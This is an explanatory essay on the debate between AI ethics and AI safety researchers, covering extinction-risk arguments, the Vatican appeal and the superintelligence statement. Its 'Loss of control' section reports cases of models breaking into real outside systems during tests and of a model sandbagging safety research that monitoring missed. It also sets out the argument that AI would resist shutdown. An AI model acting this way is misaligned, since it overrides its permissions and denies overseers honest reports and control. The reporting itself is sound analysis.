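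Counting signatures does not settle the matter, because a company president has more influence over a government than most professors do. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that the industry leaders who signed had proposed rules that "would further cement their power". They added that if the leaders really thought their current systems or immediate successors might kill everyone, the leaders should shut down their data centres.

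Swoboda and colleagues think that playing up a danger would be an odd strategy for a company, since it invites regulation. SB 1047 is a useful test, because the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it. According to Bareis and colleagues, it would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. If the industry had wanted regulation based on extreme risks, it could have supported the bill, but the journalist Garrison Lovely attributes Newsom's veto to a pressure campaign by the technology industry. Newsom said the bill could hinder innovation and overlooked dangers from smaller models. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who saw the bill as an example of lawmakers turning to speculative threats. Both views of the bill may be right, since it could take up legislators' time and also threaten the companies.

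In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which went much further than earlier proposals. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. A company racing to build superintelligence seems unlikely to profit from a law against it. Critics can fairly answer that the Act has cost the companies nothing so far, because it has not passed, and that milder rules could still favour firms large enough to comply.

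Legal action over present harms went ahead in the same months. Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. Birhane and Raji had warned about bad medical advice from language models in 2022. The suits show that the extinction debate did not stop officials from acting on present harms, though prosecutors and legislators work on separate timetables, and more might have happened without the debate.

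Companies can also profit from denying the danger. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dismiss the arguments that AI poses an extinction risk. They published it on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Anyone who discounts Sam Altman's warnings because he sells AI should discount the article's reassurance for the same reason.

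### AI capabilities after the November 2025 letter

Whether AI is highly capable, whether it can escape human control and whether it is likely to cause extinction are separate questions. Much more evidence emerged in 2026 on some of them than on others.

The clearest evidence concerns AI capability. Von der Leyen had expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, but the signatories of the November 2025 letter saw no scientific basis for this. Shrishak and Birhane also criticised Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, for saying, without giving evidence, that machines now surpassed human intelligence.

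In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Agents improved at freelance work too. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model.

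By any ordinary reading, AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, and in parts of mathematics it went beyond what people had managed. The forecast that the signatories asked von der Leyen to withdraw was roughly correct, however poor the Commission's grounds for it were, and discussion of AGI has become much harder to dismiss as unscientific.

Critics can still question how general these abilities are. In a June 2026 declaration, mathematicians warned that companies have a commercial reason to overstate what their products can do, and objected to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). More than 2,300 people endorsed the declaration, according to Leiden University (2026). It came before the autumn proofs, but the objection about measurement still applies, because a computer can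 check a proof and much other work has no such test. The best agent still fell short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects.

### Loss of control

Häggström sets out the usual reason for doubting that a very capable machine would do as it is told. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a highly intelligent system could pursue a goal that people never intended. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to achieve it if it stayed switched on, gathered resources and prevented anyone from changing the goal. It might therefore resist its makers without any malice towards them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes recent versions of this argument and holds that governments' interest in the danger exceeds what the arguments for it support.

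El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that none of the preconditions for such a catastrophe had appeared. The AI laboratories' own reports from 2026 make that claim harder to defend. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI found that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitoring mostly missed this.

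These are observed cases of AI acting against its developers' intentions, the kind of evidence critics had asked for. They fall well short of a permanent escape. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the OpenAI model was underperforming, not seizing power. Birhane could also argue, as she and Raji did about Galactica, that a story about a wayward machine leaves out the engineers, since people made the configuration mistake and chose to run the tests. That is a good argument for holding the companies responsible, but it gives little reason to think more capable models will stay under control, since people will presumably keep making mistakes with them.

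### The likelihood of extinction

Even an AI that slipped out of control for a while would not necessarily be able to kill everyone. Some sceptics argue that humanity would have many chances to intervene, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and governments can refuse to connect it to weapons. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. They take these abilities from the definition of superintelligence, so their answer explains why such a machine would be dangerous, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

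People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a system for designing medicines that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such misuse is dangerous even if AI stays under human control. But designing a poison is still far from making and spreading it, and even a terrible attack would probably leave survivors.

Published estimates of the probability of extinction are mostly opinions. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support, including some that defined dangerous AI by its supposed consciousness. They searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so they left out the blogs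 and books that contain much of the debate, as well as any events in 2026.

Safety researchers reply that extinction risk deserves attention even if its probability is low. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, says that extinction scenarios would be so catastrophic that they need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering the *Nature* editorial against doomsday talk, argues similarly that the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence people should need before investigating it.

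On its own, this principle would apply to any imagined catastrophe that was bad enough, so it needs some evidence to distinguish AI from the rest. The proofs and incidents of 2026 provide some, and they justify investigating the danger, but they do not establish its probability. Risk assessors normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and nobody has measured the probability of extinction by AI.

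## Where Birhane and safety researchers have agreed

In September 2025, Birhane helped write *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders. Her fellow drafters included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, all among the best-known people who warn of extinction. The appeal asks for action on harms that AI already causes and for a ban on superintelligence until developers meet certain conditions. People can agree on such rules without agreeing on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

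### How the group wrote the appeal

The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation convened the group for its World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome. Riccardo Luna, an Italian journalist, coordinated the work, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, was the scientific coordinator. Luna described a 100-day process and said he had looked for a mix of genders, regions and disciplines, according to *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) in LeggeZero, a newsletter written by one of the drafters.

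A copy of the appeal, titled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists 18 drafters, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Nigerian digital-rights activist Nnenna Nwakanma, several entrepreneurs and the musician will.i.am.

The group first met online. On 11 September most of the members gathered in the Vatican, while Hinton and Harari followed remotely. LeggeZero describes "intense - at times heated - discussions" as they went through the text line by line. They cut adjectives, debated new terms such as "superintelligence" and argued over commas.

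Conny Boersch, an investor in the group, expected to talk mostly about benefits such as medical breakthroughs. He recalls in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* that the group instead talked mostly about risks, including "the existential threat AI could pose to humanity itself". Members also had a lively debate about defence and security, and Boersch does not fully agree with every recommendation. Neither drafter records who took which side over "superintelligence", so Birhane's part in that argument is not public.

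### What the appeal asks for

The appeal first states that "AI is already causing significant harm" by widening inequality, concentrating power and damaging the environment. It then turns to the vast sums going into technologies that might surpass human intelligence, "what many in the AI research community refer to as 'superintelligence'". That order suits Birhane's priorities, and attributing the term to AI researchers may have let sceptics sign without adopting it themselves. Both points are inferences, because no drafter has explained the wording.

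The superintelligence clause reflects the safety researchers' concerns. It would forbid development without "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the public would also have to give clear, broad consent. The appeal does not specify who would decide when scientists agree, or how to measure consent. It never mentions extinction. The word "catastrophic" appears once, and the examples that follow are designs that cause deception, delusion, addiction or loss of autonomy. These designs are closer to what Birhane's lab later looked for in companion apps than to a machine takeover.

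Under another clause, AI systems must remain "legal objects, never subjects", without legal personhood or rights. Responsibility stays with developers, companies, users and governments. This is very close to Birhane's argument against robot rights, but she was not the only drafter with reasons to want it. According to LeggeZero, companies or politicians could use a machine to avoid blame. Benanti argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that rights should belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection.

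The appeal calls on scientists, industry leaders and policymakers to listen to data workers, who label and clean the material developers use to train AI, and to communities that AI materially harms. The influence of AI ethics is clearest in the passage on data workers.

Both sides have reasons to want independent testing, which the appeal calls for before a system's release and throughout its use. Inspectors could check whether hiring software discriminates or whether a chatbot helps people make weapons. The appeal also calls for a binding international treaty and an oversight institution with enforcement powers. LeggeZero compares this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and imagines it inspecting large AI laboratories.

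Some clauses are less strict than they sound. The appeal opposes "illegal wars of aggression" and "unwarranted mass surveillance", and those adjectives leave governments a lot of room. The wording may be a result of the debate about defence that Boersch remembers. The ban on life-or-death decisions by AI covers war, policing, border control, health care and the courts, but LeggeZero explains it partly as a rule against letting an algorithm decide alone. Under that reading, a judge or doctor could still follow a program's advice, and the protection would depend on how carefully they checked it.

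Afterwards, each side publicised the parts closest to its own work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI at the Vatican* highlighted the principle that AI must be "a tool, not an authority" and the protection of human life and dignity. In Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), Birhane called the declaration "an important move" towards a future of dignity and justice. She said that reaching that future meant confronting mass surveillance and "big tech and government use of AI and infrastructure to power genocide", and did not mention superintelligence.

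### The appeal and the letter to von der Leyen

In November, two months after asking governments to legislate on superintelligence, Birhane supported the letter asking Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast about AI. In their follow-up article, Shrishak and Birhane called talk of AGI and superintelligence unscientific.

There is no contradiction if the appeal is only a precaution. A country can forbid human cloning without expecting anyone to manage it soon, and people can support a ban on superintelligence without predicting that anyone will build one. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, makes a similar point about a later statement. The statement's loudest opponents think superintelligence is years away, he writes, and if they are right, a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development in the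 meantime.

Birhane may also have been objecting mainly to the Commission's reliance on executives with a commercial interest in AI. The appeal gives no date for superintelligence and would make developers wait for agreement among scientists. On this reading, she wanted independent evidence in both cases.

She might also have accepted the superintelligence clause for the sake of the rest of the appeal. People often compromise this way when they sign joint texts, and Boersch admits to reservations of his own. Such a compromise would explain why she supported the appeal, but the two texts would still be inconsistent.

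The texts conflict if Birhane thinks superintelligence is too vague or fanciful to base any policy on. A treaty about it would then be as misguided as a budget based on it, and the appeal's reference to technologies "with the potential to surpass human intelligence" would need the kind of evidence the letter demanded from von der Leyen. The end of Shrishak and Birhane's article is broad enough to allow this reading. But most of the article concerns money and policy that depend on executives' predictions, so the narrower objection is more likely. Birhane does not appear to have explained publicly how she reconciles the texts.

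### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

Between the appeal and the letter, the Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg reported it on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first condition matches the Vatican appeal word for word, which is probably not a coincidence, since Tegmark worked on the appeal and leads the institute.

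The October statement leaves out almost everything else in the appeal, including liability, data workers and the environment. Its introduction does mention "potential human extinction", and it defines superintelligence more precisely than the appeal does, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An ethics researcher could easily support the appeal but decline to sign the statement.

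It is unclear whether Birhane signed the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Harari, Benanti and will.i.am among the supporters, but not Birhane. This is only weak evidence that she did not sign, because the statement has 71,390 signatures and the announcement names only a few dozen people.

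Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, objected that a ban would need a global body with dangerous amounts of power. His objection applies more directly to the Vatican appeal, which explicitly asks for an institution with enforcement powers. Russell, whom Hardin quotes in the launch announcement, had described the October statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Described that way, it resembles the pre-release testing that Birhane wants for ordinary AI products, except that nobody yet knows what test would show that a superintelligence was controllable.

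### Bengio's argument that the concerns are compatible

A year before the Vatican meeting, Pillay (2024) asked Bengio in a *TIME* interview, *Yoshua Bengio*, why the two communities were so hostile to each other. Bengio suspected that people who had fought for one cause for years felt pushed aside when somebody began talking about another. He said he had spoken up about AI and human rights for much longer than about existential risk. He compared the two concerns to adapting to climate change, which is shorter-term, and limiting it, which is longer-term, and said people must do both. Either way, he said, governments need a say in how companies develop AI.

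He also argued that anyone who fears extinction has to care about human rights. "If we lose democracy, we're cooked," he said. He reasoned that a dictator surrounded by flatterers would not hear honest warnings about AI and could make a catastrophic decision.

This gives safety researchers a good reason to support work on surveillance and disinformation, but it gives Birhane much less reason to spend time on extinction. The climate comparison has the same weakness, because adaptation and mitigation both respond to warming that scientists have measured, while Birhane doubts the evidence for superintelligence.

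### Who writes papers with whom

The Vatican group was unusual, because researchers in the two fields seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

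Safety score = safety keywords matched ÷ all safety and ethics keywords matched

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety). They found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, with only 609, or 9.5%, in between. They then scored authors the same way and mapped their co-authorships, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. With two groups of roughly equal size, chance would produce about half. The division is real, but the figure probably exaggerates it. They labelled authors by their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both people towards the safety label. They also classed 51% of the mapped authors as mixed, but their percentages are consistent only if there are two groups, so the calculation seems to leave the mixed authors out or assign them to one side.

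Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the dispute. Five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence of separation.

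The study doesn't cover journals or preprints, and people can read each other's work without writing papers together. Its proposals include conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to collaborate, and shared tests of whether a model both resists manipulation and treats groups fairly. It also suggests that ethics researchers use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in their audits. That might help show how hateful training data affects what a model does, which Birhane's dataset audits leave open.

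In 2022 Birhane co-wrote a classification of language models' risks with Geoffrey Irving and Zachary Kenton, who both work on AI safety. Another co-author was the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has since proposed a way to connect present harms to existential risk.

### Existential risk from accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. In the "decisive" route, a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

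Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040, where each failure makes the next one worse and no superintelligence is involved. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and badly secured household devices let attackers into important networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

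If this is possible, Birhane's work on surveillance and deception also bears on existential risk. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators who watch for problems building up across sectors. The Vatican appeal's treaty and its testing of ordinary products would fit that combination fairly well.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses of civilisation by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that recovery is impossible. The argument is more convincing for a global catastrophe than for extinction, and Kasirzadeh allows for that weaker version.

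The 2040 scenario is also speculative by Birhane's standards, because nobody has measured how likely these failures are to combine. But researchers can observe its early stages, such as fraud or loss of trust, and check whether one problem makes another worse.

### What the appeal left unsettled

The appeal does not rank its 11 principles, so a regulator who could afford only one team of inspectors would still have to choose between auditing welfare software and testing the newest model for dangerous abilities. It also doesn't say how funders should divide money between the two fields. According to Roytburg and Miller, people on the engineering side also complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a model. Birhane's audits are less open to that complaint than most, because they include counts and code.

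The drafters also differ in how much they trust companies. Bengio told Pillay that making models more capable is acceptable if safety work keeps up, but he thought it was not keeping up at the leading companies. Birhane expects companies to act mainly under legal or public pressure. Boersch, a technology investor, worries that Europe regulates while the United States and China invest.

Forecasts remain the hardest subject to agree on. Supporting the October statement, Bengio said AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". Less than three weeks later, scientists published the letter to von der Leyen with Birhane's support. The argument resumed when Pope Leo published an encyclical on AI in May 2026. According to The Verge's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wished it had taken AGI and superintelligence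 "more seriously", and Ball thought it relied too much on "traditional academia/civil society talking points".

Boersch wrote that the Vatican group planned to meet again for three days from 15 July 2026, this time to discuss AI and nuclear risk. AI could contribute to a nuclear war without being superintelligent, so the members could work on that danger without first agreeing on forecasts.
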